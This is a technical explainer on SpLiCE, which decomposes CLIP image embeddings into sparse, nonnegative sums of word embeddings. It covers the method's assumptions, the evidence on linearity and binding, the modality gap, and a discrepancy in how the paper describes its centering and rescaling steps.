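# Describing CLIP image embeddings as sparse, nonnegative sums of words

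## CLIP embeddings and what it means to rewrite one in words

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network takes an image, the other takes text, and each returns a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings an image's embedding close to that of a fitting caption. Engineers use CLIP embeddings to label photographs, search picture collections and steer image generators, but nobody can tell what a picture shows by looking at the numbers.

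Sparse word decomposition is an attempt to make CLIP embeddings readable by rebuilding an image's embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of a few ordinary words, with no negative weights. For example, the embedding of a photograph of a cat in a bathroom becomes a weighted sum of the embeddings of "cat", "shower" and "sink". The best-known method is SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings), which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*.

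### From captions to vectors

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They used the text that came with each image as its description, without sorting the images into categories. The sample caption in their diagram, "Pepper the aussie pup", gives a fair idea of these texts.

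Training processes the pairs in batches. For a batch of N pairs, the image network produces N vectors and the text network produces another N, all scaled to length 1. The next step is to take the dot product of each image vector with each text vector by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Of the N² products, N belong to true pairs. The training loss measures how well the products identify the right caption for each image among the N captions, and the right image for each caption among the N images. Training adjusts both networks until the true pairs tend to have the highest products. The method is called contrastive because it compares each image with the wrong captions as well as the right one.

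The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their cosine similarity. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP's training compares an image and a text only through the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

This is enough for zero-shot classification, which means classifying images into categories that CLIP was not specifically trained on. The user writes each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a cat.", embeds the sentences and the image, and picks the label whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image. For example, if embeddings had three entries, the image might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), the text for "cat" (1, 0, 0) and the text for "dog" (0.6, 0, 0.8). The image's similarity to "cat" is then 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 and to "dog" 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so it gets the label "cat".

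Real scores are much closer together. The code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* shows the output for one image from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes: snake 65.31%, turtle 12.29%, sweet pepper 3.83%, then lizard and crocodile at just under 2% each. The code computes these percentages by multiplying each cosine similarity by 100 and applying the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The percentages imply that the cosine similarity for "snake" was only 0.017 higher than for "turtle" and 0.028 higher than for "sweet pepper". These small differences in angle carry enough information for CLIP to match the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

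### Why nobody can read the numbers

Bhalla and colleagues used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP for their main experiments. Its embeddings have 512 entries and are dense, meaning that practically all of the entries are nonzero for every image. The training loss gives no reason to expect one entry to stand for fur and another for tiles.

Rotating the whole 512-dimensional space, images and texts together, would change the numbers in each embedding but preserve every dot product. The loss and every zero-shot label would therefore stay the same. Single entries may still line up with something recognizable as an accident of how networks learn, but CLIP's objective does not tie any particular entry to a meaning.

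A rotation of the embedding space doesn't change where an image lies relative to the other embeddings. Some of those embeddings represent words, so words are a natural choice for describing the image.

### Why a ranked list of words is not a decomposition

The simplest approach is to run zero-shot classification with thousands of everyday words in place of the class names, and keep the words that score highest. Similarity scores are a sensible way to compare many images against one phrase. *Text2Concept* (Moayeri et al., 2023) embedded ImageNet images with a different network, used a linear map to convert the embeddings to CLIP's space, and sorted the classes by their average similarity to the phrase "in a tree". The top classes did often appear in trees.

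Comparing one image with many words causes problems because the words overlap in meaning. *SuperCLIP* (2025), which proposes a change to how CLIP learns, ranks words by their CLIP similarity to photographs in the COCO dataset. "Zebras" comes first and "zebra" fifth. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at scale, synonyms in the vocabulary push the scores toward uniformly positive values, so far too many words count as detected. Its method, GRACE, needs an extra network that raises or lowers each word's score for each image.

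Words with opposite meanings also have similar CLIP embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.72 across 71 pairs of antonyms, and 0.87 between a word and the same word with "not" in front of it. An image will therefore tend to score similarly against both members of a pair, whichever one is true of it.

The three-entry CLIP shows what goes wrong. Add the words "kitten" and "sink" to it and compare the similarity scores with the weights that actually rebuild the image embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0):

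| Word | Embedding | Similarity to the image | Weight needed to rebuild it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| kitten | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.77 | 0 |
| sink | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| dog | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0 |

Keeping only the two best-scoring words would give "cat" and "kitten" and miss the sink. A list of all four would include "dog", which scores 0.48, not far below "sink", only because it resembles "cat". The image embedding is exactly 0.8 times "cat" plus 0.6 times "sink", so it doesn't need "dog". The scores also don't work as weights. Multiplying each word's embedding by its score and adding the results gives roughly (1.83, 0.60, 0.60), which is twice as long as the image embedding. Its third entry is as large as its second, which represents the sink, even though the image embedding's third entry is zero.

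Suppose the image embedding z is a weighted sum of word embeddings, z = Cw, where the columns of C are the word embeddings and w holds their weights. The similarity scores are then Cᵀz = CᵀCw. The matrix CᵀC holds the similarity of every word to every other word, so each score mixes the word's own weight with the weights of the words similar to it. Scores and weights are guaranteed to match only if all the word embeddings are perpendicular to each other. That is impossible for SpLiCE's vocabulary of 15,000 words and phrases, because a 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions.

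Ranking words by similarity also fails when no single word fits. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) set out to describe in words vectors taken from the weights of CLIP's image network. These vectors are not image embeddings, but they can be placed in the same space and pose the same problem. Picking the most similar words often gave incomplete or misleading descriptions. In their example, a vector represents a red apple, and the word list has "red" and "apple" but no phrase for both. Picking the nearest word may give either one and lose the combination. They switched to a sparse, nonnegative sum, which can include both words because each accounts for something the other leaves out.

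### The target

What these methods look for is

z ≈ Cw, with every entry of w at least 0 and most of them exactly 0.

Here z is the image embedding and C is the dictionary, whose columns are the embeddings of the words in the vocabulary. (SpLiCE first shifts the image and word embeddings to remove a constant offset between them.) The list w has one weight per word, and the number of nonzero weights is the sparsity level.

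Without the two conditions on w, the formula would be nearly meaningless. The dictionary has 15,000 words in only 512 dimensions, so if weights could take either sign, some set of 512 words would reproduce any vector exactly, even random noise. The equation would have infinitely many solutions and no reason to prefer one. Requiring few words and nonnegative weights makes a solution a possible description of the image, but it also rules out most exact solutions, which is why the formula uses ≈ instead of =.

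One decomposition that Bhalla and colleagues published is of a COCO photograph whose human caption mentions a cat, a bathtub, a bathroom and a toilet. The largest weights are on "cat" and "shower" (0.05 each), followed by "tabby cat", "scratching" and "shampoo" (0.03 each) and "sink" (0.02).

A person could guess the picture from this. The weights are small because the fitting procedure shrinks them, but only their relative sizes matter because SpLiCE then scales the rebuilt vector back to length 1. The list differs from a caption. "Toilet" and "bathtub" are missing from the top, while "shampoo" and "scratching" are there even though the caption mentions nothing like them. "Cat" and "tabby cat" both appear, so words with overlapping meanings can still share the weight. For an image with the caption "A knife stabbing an orange with a sad face", the top word is "vitamin c", followed by "oranges",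 "fresh orange", "depression" and "unhappy". The top seven words don't include the knife.

A decomposition has one practical advantage over a ranked list, which is that it can fail a test. The words and weights define a new vector, the reconstruction, and anyone can put it in the place of the original embedding and see whether CLIP's labels stay the same. If they change, the words have left out something that mattered. A list of high-scoring words makes no such prediction. (How well the reconstructions do depends heavily on how many words they may use.)

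### Earlier work, and the three aims of SpLiCE

Sparse coding describes a signal with a few elements from a large stock, an idea Bhalla and colleagues trace to neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field wrote about learning a sparse code for natural images. In 1997, they proposed that V1, the brain's primary visual cortex, might use sparse coding with an overcomplete basis, which has more elements than dimensions. Computational linguists later applied sparsity to the meanings of words. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell proposed a "non-negative sparse embedding" in 2012, and Faruqui and colleagues published sparse, overcomplete word vectors in 2015. SpLiCE is based on the view, drawn from both fields, that a model of meaning should be sparse if people are to recognize their own concepts in it.

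The most similar method in computer vision is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues named in a 2020 paper. It first scores its input on a list of human-understandable concepts, then solves its task from those scores. A bird classifier, for example, might score features of the beak, the wings and the colour of the breast, and use the scores to predict the species. The original method needs training data in which experts have labelled the concepts. Later versions for models like CLIP avoid this labelling by using a large language model to write the concept list. The list is still tied to one task, so a vocabulary written for telling birds apart is not much help with images of kitchens.

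Two papers from 2023 came closer to SpLiCE. Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal wrote CLIP image embeddings as sparse linear combinations of concept vectors, but they used a separate dictionary for each task and allowed negative weights. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the image embedding into a sum of contributions from layers, attention heads and image patches, and used text to describe each contribution. They found, for instance, heads that specialize in location or shape. Their method explains where in CLIP a feature arises, but it does not give a short description of one image.

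Bhalla and colleagues released SpLiCE in February 2024 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference that year. It needs no training or concept labels and uses one vocabulary for all tasks. The authors set three requirements for a decomposition.

The units of the description should be readable, so the method uses words and two-word phrases such as "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party", on the argument that language is the interface people already have. Other methods first find directions inside a network and then have to work out what each one means, and that interpretation can be wrong.

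The description should also use few words. Bhalla and colleagues cite a finding that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts, and linguistic studies in which participants used up to 20 properties to describe a thing. For practical use, they recommend about 10 to 30 words per image.

The weights should also be nonnegative. A few concepts have a natural opposite, as day has night, but it is hard to say what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean in an image. CLIP doesn't represent antonyms as opposite vectors either. If it did, their cosine similarity would be −1, but the average over the 71 antonym pairs is 0.14, even after SpLiCE shifts its word vectors. SpLiCE therefore includes antonyms in the vocabulary as separate words, so that a dark scene can be described with a positive weight on "night" instead of a negative weight on "day".

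If negative weights were allowed in the three-entry example, 1.07 of "kitten" minus 0.37 of "dog" plus 0.6 of "sink" would rebuild the image embedding just as exactly as 0.8 of "cat" plus 0.6 of "sink" does. But a reader of the longer sum would have to work out what a negative amount of "dog" means in a photograph of a cat.

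## Why an image embedding might be a sum of a few word embeddings

CLIP's training loss compares whole images with whole captions, so it doesn't guarantee that an image embedding will be a sum of word embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues worked out a set of conditions under which a sparse, nonnegative decomposition must exist. They don't claim that the conditions hold exactly, but the conditions are still useful because each one can fail separately, and each failure affects the word list differently.

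### The conditions

The argument starts from a simplified model of where images and captions come from. Behind each image or caption is a list ω (omega) with one entry per concept. An entry is zero if the concept is absent, and it grows with the concept's prominence. A second list, ε (epsilon), holds whatever has no semantic content, such as the camera angle and lighting of a photograph or the sentence structure of a caption. One function, h_img, turns ω and ε into an image, and another, h_txt, turns them into a text. Nobody can observe ω or ε directly. If f is CLIP's image network and g its text network, the conditions are:

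1. Scenes are sparse. At most α entries of ω are nonzero, where α is far smaller than the number of concepts.
2. CLIP is invariant to ε. A cat photographed from two angles gets the same embedding.
3. CLIP is linear in ω. The embedding of a scene with a cat and a sink is the cat's contribution plus the sink's, and each contribution grows in proportion to its entry in ω.
4. The two networks agree. An image and a text with the same ω get the same embedding.
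5. Each concept is a word. The text for a scene containing only the concept "cat" is the word "cat".

The main text of the paper's final version omits the condition about words, but the proof in the appendix still relies on it.

CLIP's embeddings can be linear in concepts without being linear in pixels. The mapping from concepts to pixels is highly nonlinear, and CLIP would have to undo it. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to "inverse graphics", the idea that a vision system recovers the description from which a graphics program could have drawn the picture.

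### The proof

Proposition 1 is that, under these conditions, the image embedding equals Cw, where w has no negative entries and at most α nonzero ones. The proof writes ω as a sum of single concepts, ω = Σ ωᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the list with a 1 for concept i and zeros elsewhere. It then rewrites the image embedding one step at a time:

| The image embedding equals | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| f(h_img(ω, ε)) | the model of where images come from |
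| f(h_img(ω)) | invariance to ε |
| f(h_img(Σ ωᵢeᵢ)) | ω is a sum of single concepts |
| Σ ωᵢ f(h_img(eᵢ)) | linearity |
| Σ ωᵢ g(h_txt(eᵢ)) | agreement between the networks |
| Σ ωᵢ g(word i) = Cω | each concept is a word |

Setting w = ω finishes the proof. The weights can't be negative because the entries of ω are amounts, and few of them are nonzero because scenes are sparse.

Once the proof applies the linearity assumption, the image embedding is already a sparse sum with one vector per concept, and the last two steps only replace those vectors with word embeddings. So the proof mostly reduces the question to whether CLIP is in fact linear in concepts.

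Even if it were, the proposition would only show that a correct word list exists. Another short list from such a large vocabulary might fit almost as well, and the proof gives no way to tell which list is correct.

Linearity also can't be exactly true of CLIP, because CLIP scales every embedding to length 1. Doubling every entry of ω would double the length of a linear embedding, but the scaling would undo the change. At best, linearity describes the direction of an embedding, so the weights can't be used to count objects. If three cats on a plain background triple the "cat" entry and change nothing else, the scaled embedding is the same as for one cat.

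### Testing linearity with collages

Bhalla and colleagues tested linearity by combining pairs of inputs. They put one image in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter, and embedded the result. They then fitted this joint embedding as a weighted sum of the two images' separate embeddings. For text, they did the same with two captions joined end to end. If the model were perfectly linear, the cosine similarity between the fitted sum and the joint embedding would be 1.

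| Data | Weights of the two parts | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet images | 0.48 ± 0.09 and 0.45 ± 0.09 | 0.76 ± 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.45 ± 0.08 and 0.42 ± 0.08 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
| MIT-States images (objects in various states) | 0.48 ± 0.09 and 0.45 ± 0.09 | 0.76 ± 0.05 |
| COCO captions | 0.59 ± 0.12 and 0.47 ± 0.12 | 0.88 ± 0.04 |

They conclude that the joint embedding is approximately the average of its parts. The weights fit that description, but the approximation is loose. The squared cosine between an embedding and its fitted sum is the share of the embedding's squared length that lies along the sum. That share is about 58% for a collage and 77% for a joined caption. Some of the collage's remainder may come from its format, which shrinks the pictures and leaves two quarters blank.

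A cosine of 0.76 needs a baseline, since even unrelated images have somewhat similar CLIP embeddings. From the averages in the table, and assuming a least-squares fit, we estimate that an unrelated third image would score very roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The collages score clearly higher, so their embeddings do have additive structure.

The test covers only the easiest kind of combination, though. It adds embeddings of whole images, not of words, and the two images don't interact, so a collage of a cat and a sink doesn't show a cat in a sink. The test doesn't check whether CLIP adds an object's colour to its shape, or how CLIP handles relations and numbers of objects. It also doesn't compare a collage with the same collage after swapping the two images, even though a sum would be the same for both.

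### Additive phrases and "ideal words"

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) looked for additive structure in phrase embeddings. In a set of phrases they call decomposable, the embedding of "a red car", for example, is the sum of a vector shared by all the phrases, a vector for "red" and a vector for "car". The "red" vector is the same for every object, so changing "red" to "blue" shifts the embeddings of "a red car" and "a red house" by the same vector.

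They also proved that CLIP's text embeddings are decomposable exactly when the model treats the parts as independent given the image, so that the probability it assigns to "red car" is the probability of "red" times the probability of "car". CLIP's similarity scores act as logarithms of probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. This gives some reason to expect additivity, because it's usually possible to judge an object's colour and its kind separately.

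However, the vectors that add up best are averages over many phrases rather than the embeddings of single words. Trager and colleagues call these vectors ideal words. To get the one for "red", they average the embeddings of all the phrases that contain "red" and subtract the average over all phrases. For phrases made from the 115 adjectives and 245 objects in MIT-States, the average squared distance between a phrase's embedding and the sum of its ideal words was 0.23. The distance was 0.43 when they used the average of the two real word embeddings instead, and two of the phrases were typically 0.78 apart. On UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, the three figures were 0.16, 0.51 and 0.58, so the average of the real words was only a little closer to a phrase's embedding than another shoe phrase typically was.

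SpLiCE's dictionary consists of real words, so these results are evidence against its approach. But the comparison is harsh, because it sets both weights to one half, while SpLiCE fits the weights and can add more words. Real words did better than full phrases at labeling MIT-States images with an adjective and an object. CLIP got both right for 7.7% of images using full phrases, 10.0% using separate real words and 11.5% using ideal words.

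Some of the additivity does not depend on meaning. Trager and colleagues found that even a text network with random weights gives roughly additive embeddings to phrases that share words. Only the trained network showed the pattern for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which share no words. Additivity was weaker for idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "black friday". "Green house" is a similar case, because "house" changes the meaning of "green".

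### Red cubes and blue balls

A sum doesn't record the order or grouping of its terms. "Red cube, blue ball" and "blue cube, red ball" use the same four words, so if the weights are also the same, their reconstructions are identical. Neither reconstruction shows which attribute belongs to which object, which researchers call binding.

SpLiCE's vocabulary includes two-word phrases, but an entry for "red cube" helps with binding (recording which color belongs to which object) only to the extent that phrase embeddings are *not* additive. If "red cube" is a shared vector plus "red" plus "cube", and the other phrases follow the same pattern, then "red cube" plus "blue ball" exactly equals "blue cube" plus "red ball", so the additivity that makes word decompositions possible also erases binding.

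This would be harmless if CLIP ignored binding anyway, and there is good evidence that it mostly does when matching images to captions. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced a test in *Winoground* with two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a much larger test, with more than 50,000 cases, in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. In one part, a model has to choose between the right caption and one with the adjectives swapped. For a picture of a crouched cat by an open door, the false caption describes an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 56% on spatial relations, such as whether the dog is behind the tree or the tree is behind the dog, and 61% on verbs.

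Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute this to the training task. When they shuffled the words in captions, or shuffled patches of the images, most models became only slightly less accurate at matching images with captions. A model can therefore do well at CLIP's training task by treating a caption as a bag of words, because a batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in different orders.

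But CLIP's image embeddings also contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes with two objects. When CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped, it scored 0.56, 0.51 and 0.50 on three datasets, which is about chance. They then trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings alone to name the colour or other attribute of a given object. These scored 0.95 to 0.99 on combinations of attribute and object that were missing from the training data. On text embeddings, the classifiers scored 0.99 to 1.00.

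In another experiment, a classifier had to tell from the image embedding whether a red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes. A bag of words would barely change when the red sphere appeared, because it would already contain "red" and "sphere". The classifier scored above 0.80 with up to 35 objects, while matching images to captions stayed at chance.

So a word list can lose information that the original embedding has. Checking whether CLIP's zero-shot labels stay the same probably won't reveal this loss, because matching images with text hardly uses binding. A classifier trained directly on image embeddings could use binding, and might be less accurate when reconstructions replace the original embeddings.

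The newest evidence suggests that CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly a sum of vectors for whole objects. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) estimated one vector for each object, such as a red cube, and rebuilt two-object scenes by adding the vectors. On one dataset, the sums explained 75% of the variation in image embeddings and 90% in text embeddings, rising to 84% and 92% when an object's vector could depend on its position in the scene. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's produced an embedding that behaved like that of a scene with the first object replaced by the second.

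The difficulty is in deriving an object's vector from its concepts. Uselis and colleagues found that a simple neural network could not predict the vector from the object's colour and shape, as if CLIP had learned each combination separately. A dictionary of complete objects would therefore fit CLIP's embeddings better than a dictionary of words, but it would need an entry for every combination.

Researchers disagree about whether any model like CLIP could represent binding correctly. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the embedding of an image of two objects should be close to each object's embedding and far from those of all other objects. If the embeddings of all objects sum to roughly zero, the best direction for the image embedding is that of the two objects' sum. From requirements like these, they prove that no such space can correctly represent both basic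 content and any one of binding, spatial relations or negation. Uselis and colleagues dispute that basic content and binding conflict. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic scenes, and with enough data the models recognized both single concepts and whole objects, including new combinations. These models combine concepts by multiplying instead of adding. If a future CLIP learned to do the same, sums of single-word embeddings would probably describe its image embeddings less well than they describe those of today's CLIP.

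Adding text embeddings causes problems in image search. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports that the text embedding of a single object works almost perfectly for finding its attributes. But averaging the embeddings of several objects into one query lowered recall among the top ten results from 0.230 for ordinary CLIP to 0.094.

### How the other conditions fail

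Sparsity is the most plausible condition for a photograph of a cat in a bathroom, but it is much less plausible for one of a crowded street. If every object also has a colour, a material and a position, the list of concepts quickly grows long. Koishigarina and colleagues found that the accuracy of their classifiers on CLIP image embeddings fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many.

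CLIP embeddings also encode how a picture was taken. SpLiCE decompositions include entries such as "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", which describe the photograph rather than its contents. If the vocabulary has no suitable phrase, the reconstruction omits that information. Bhalla and colleagues interpret a low cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original embedding partly as a sign of such omissions.

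Concepts and words don't match one to one. Some concepts need several words. The first version of SpLiCE allowed only single words, so it had no entry for "butter chicken". The final version allows two-word phrases, but nothing longer. A single word can also cover several concepts. Nouns dominate SpLiCE's decompositions across datasets, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is because a noun like "lemon" already includes "yellow" and "fruit". The absence of "yellow" from a decomposition therefore doesn't mean that the colour is missing from CLIP's embedding.

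Agreement between the two networks fails most visibly, because CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space. SpLiCE corrects for this by subtracting an average from each, but that can only remove a constant offset. Koishigarina and colleagues found another kind of disagreement: the directions their classifiers used to read binding from images had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20 with the directions used for text. Multiplying the text embeddings by a single trained matrix raised this similarity to between 0.65 and 0.78, and on one dataset raised CLIP's accuracy at rejecting swapped captions from 0.58 to 0.95.

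## Subtracting the average image and the average word

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings the modality gap (a modality is a kind of data, such as images or text). SpLiCE corrects for this gap by centering the embeddings, which means subtracting the average image vector from every image vector and the average word vector from every word vector.

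### How far apart images and texts are

Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding for 5,000 COCO images and their captions. For comparison, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart.

Bhalla and colleagues measured cosine similarities on COCO instead, using OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The average similarity was about 0.3 between two images, about 0.3 between two captions, and about zero between an image and a caption. Two unrelated photographs therefore typically have more similar embeddings than a photograph and an unrelated caption.

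These averages also measure how much of an embedding is the same for every input. In a large set of unit vectors, the average cosine similarity between pairs equals the squared length of the average vector. An average similarity of 0.3 between images therefore means that the average image vector has a length of about 0.55, and that about 30% of a typical image embedding's squared length is common to all images. The average similarity of zero between images and captions means that their average vectors are roughly perpendicular.

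In OpenAI's original CLIP, the common part is larger. Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.47 between images and 0.51 between captions. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, compared the length of each average vector with the spread around it, before CLIP scales the embeddings to length 1. Their ratios were 0.94 for images and 1.03 for captions, which imply common parts of 47% and 51%, nearly identical to Liang and colleagues' results.

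Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that a few of the 512 entries account for most of the gap. Most entries have nearly the same average for images and texts. Two entries are enough to tell every COCO image from every caption.

### Competing explanations for the gap

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the networks' random starting weights. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone around one direction. In an untrained ResNet, for example, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Different starting weights produce different cones, so the embeddings from CLIP's two networks are already separated before training.

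Training then keeps the image and text embeddings apart. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings to close the gap, the training loss went up. They also trained a CLIP model on COCO after shrinking the initial gap to 0.04, and the gap grew back to 0.75, compared with 1.30 in a model with an ordinary start. The starting weights therefore affect the gap but don't fully explain it. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a gap even after removing several proposed causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself.

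Schrodi and colleagues argue that the main cause is an imbalance of information. A caption mentions only a few of the things in an image, and the image network can't predict which ones. This limits how similar a matching image and caption can become. The training loss can still fall if images become less similar to the wrong captions, which pushes image and caption embeddings apart.

They tested this on synthetic images of digits, with captions that listed more or fewer of each digit's attributes. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete, and with full captions, training closed even a large initial gap. They also trained models on real web images, and the gap was larger when they deleted half or three quarters of each caption. This second experiment is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because it changed the proposed cause on real data.

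If the explanation is right, image embeddings may contain information that captions rarely mention. Subtracting an average doesn't supply words for that information, so word decompositions may miss it. The gap is still common in newer models, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026).

### Why uncentered words cannot reach an image

The gap is especially harmful when weights can't be negative. If every word has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average word, then so does every nonnegative sum of words. This is because the sum's component along the average direction is at least 0.8 times the total weight, and its length is at most the total weight. An image perpendicular to the average word therefore has a cosine similarity of at most √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any such sum, no matter how many words the sum contains. Negative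 weights could avoid this limit, because subtracting one word from another cancels what they have in common.

The figure of 0.8 is realistic. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, centering lowered the average similarity between a word and its negation from 0.87 to 0.61. If those words are typical, the drop implies that about two thirds of the squared length of a word's embedding is common to all words, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the average word. The drop for antonyms gives the same estimate. The embeddings of single words are therefore much closer together than those of captions.

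The problem grows as more words are added, because their common part accumulates while their differences partly cancel. The sum of ten equally weighted words that share only this common part would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the average word, so it would point in almost the same direction whichever ten words were used.

Nonnegative sums of centered word vectors can produce every vector that sums with weights of either sign can produce. After subtracting the average word, and before rescaling, the word vectors of the whole vocabulary add up to zero. The negative of any word vector is therefore the sum of all the others, so positive weights on the other words can replace a negative weight.

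The argument requires the average to come from the vocabulary itself, as it does in SpLiCE. The average COCO caption would not guarantee the same result. The argument also puts no useful limit on the number of words, so it doesn't show that a *short* list will fit. (The effect of omitting centering on accuracy is a separate, experimental question.)

### The steps, and why the last does not undo the first

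SpLiCE's full procedure is:

1. Average the embeddings of the COCO training images to get the image mean, and average the embeddings of the vocabulary to get the word mean.
2. Subtract the word mean from each word's embedding and rescale the result to length 1. These vectors form the dictionary C.
3. Subtract the image mean from the embedding of the image to be described, and rescale the result to length 1.
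4. Find a few nonnegative weights w for which Cw is close to this centered image vector.
5. Rescale Cw to length 1, add the image mean, and rescale again.

Step 5 puts the reconstruction back among the image embeddings so that CLIP can compare it with class names in the usual way. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that narrowing the gap between image and text embeddings after training can reduce performance, which is a reason not to leave both groups centered, even though that would be simpler.

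However, step 5 doesn't exactly reverse step 3. For example, if an image embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the image mean is (0, 0.8), subtracting the mean gives (0.6, 0), which rescales to (1, 0). Even if the words reproduce (1, 0) perfectly, adding the mean back gives (1, 0.8), which rescales to about (0.78, 0.62). The cosine similarity between this result and the original embedding is only 0.97.

The mistake comes from discarding the centered vector's length, which was 0.6 before rescaling. Multiplying the fitted vector by 0.6 before adding the mean would recover the original exactly. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) avoids the problem by subtracting the mean, fitting the remainder without rescaling it, and adding the mean back.

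The error is smaller for a typical image than in the example. If the average similarity between images is 0.3, a typical centered vector has a length of about 0.84 before rescaling. Treating that length as 1 gives a cosine similarity of about 0.997 between the reconstruction and the original embedding when the fit is perfect. Bhalla and colleagues found that reconstructions from 512 words matched CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, so the rescaling probably does little harm on average.

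More seriously, the paper describes step 5 in two different ways. The text rescales Cw before adding the mean, but the reconstruction formula adds the mean to Cw directly. The difference matters because the penalty on the weights makes Cw short, as the paper notes. An appendix explains why Cw needs rescaling, so the text probably describes the intended method, but it's still worth checking which version the released code follows before using it.

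The choice can change an image's label. In the two-entry example, let class A have the text embedding (0.96, 0.28) and class B (0.28, 0.96). Suppose also that the fit has the right direction but, before any rescaling, a length of only 0.3:

| Vector given to the classifier | Value | Cosine with the original | Score for A | Score for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original embedding | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
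| Fit rescaled to length 1, then mean added | (0.78, 0.62) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Mean added to the short fit | (0.35, 0.94) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Fit rescaled to length 0.6, then mean added | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The original embedding is classified as B. The version described in SpLiCE's text is classified as A, while the version in the formula is classified as B by a larger margin than the original.

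Let u be the direction of the centered image, a the length given to it, μ the image mean and t the text embedding of a class. The score of the class is proportional to a(u · t) + μ · t. The second term is the same for every image, so it adds a fixed bonus for class names that resemble the average image. This bonus counts for too little if a is too large, and can outweigh what is distinctive about the image if a is too small.

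The length that SpLiCE discards after subtracting the mean indicates how unusual an image is. Levi and Gilboa found that an embedding's similarity to the mean is an almost perfect measure of its average similarity to all the others, with a correlation of 0.9998 on COCO. Embeddings of common subjects are closer to the mean, so subtracting it leaves a shorter vector for an ordinary image than for an unusual one. SpLiCE rescales both vectors to length 1, which exaggerates what is distinctive about ordinary images the most.

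Restoring the mean also inflates the similarity between reconstructions and the original embeddings. The image mean alone has an average cosine similarity of about 0.55 with the embeddings of COCO images, so a score of 0.6 after restoring the mean would be only a small improvement from the words.

### The average image in words

If the image mean contained information about particular objects, subtracting it might remove that information from the word list. To check, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the mean into words. With uncentered words, the result was "closeup", "flickr" and "posed". With centered words, it was "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". They concluded that centering removes information about the modality but no content that distinguishes one image from another.

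The words support the view that the mean mostly represents "this is a picture". They can't rule out other content, because a short list leaves out whatever the words fit poorly. "Flickr" may be on the list because COCO's photographs came from Flickr, so part of the mean may describe COCO rather than images in general.

Subtracting the same vector from every image embedding doesn't erase the differences between images, so little content is lost. But a SpLiCE decomposition then describes how an image differs from the average COCO photograph, so a feature that all COCO photographs share may be missing from the list of words even if it is plainly visible.

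### Images unlike COCO

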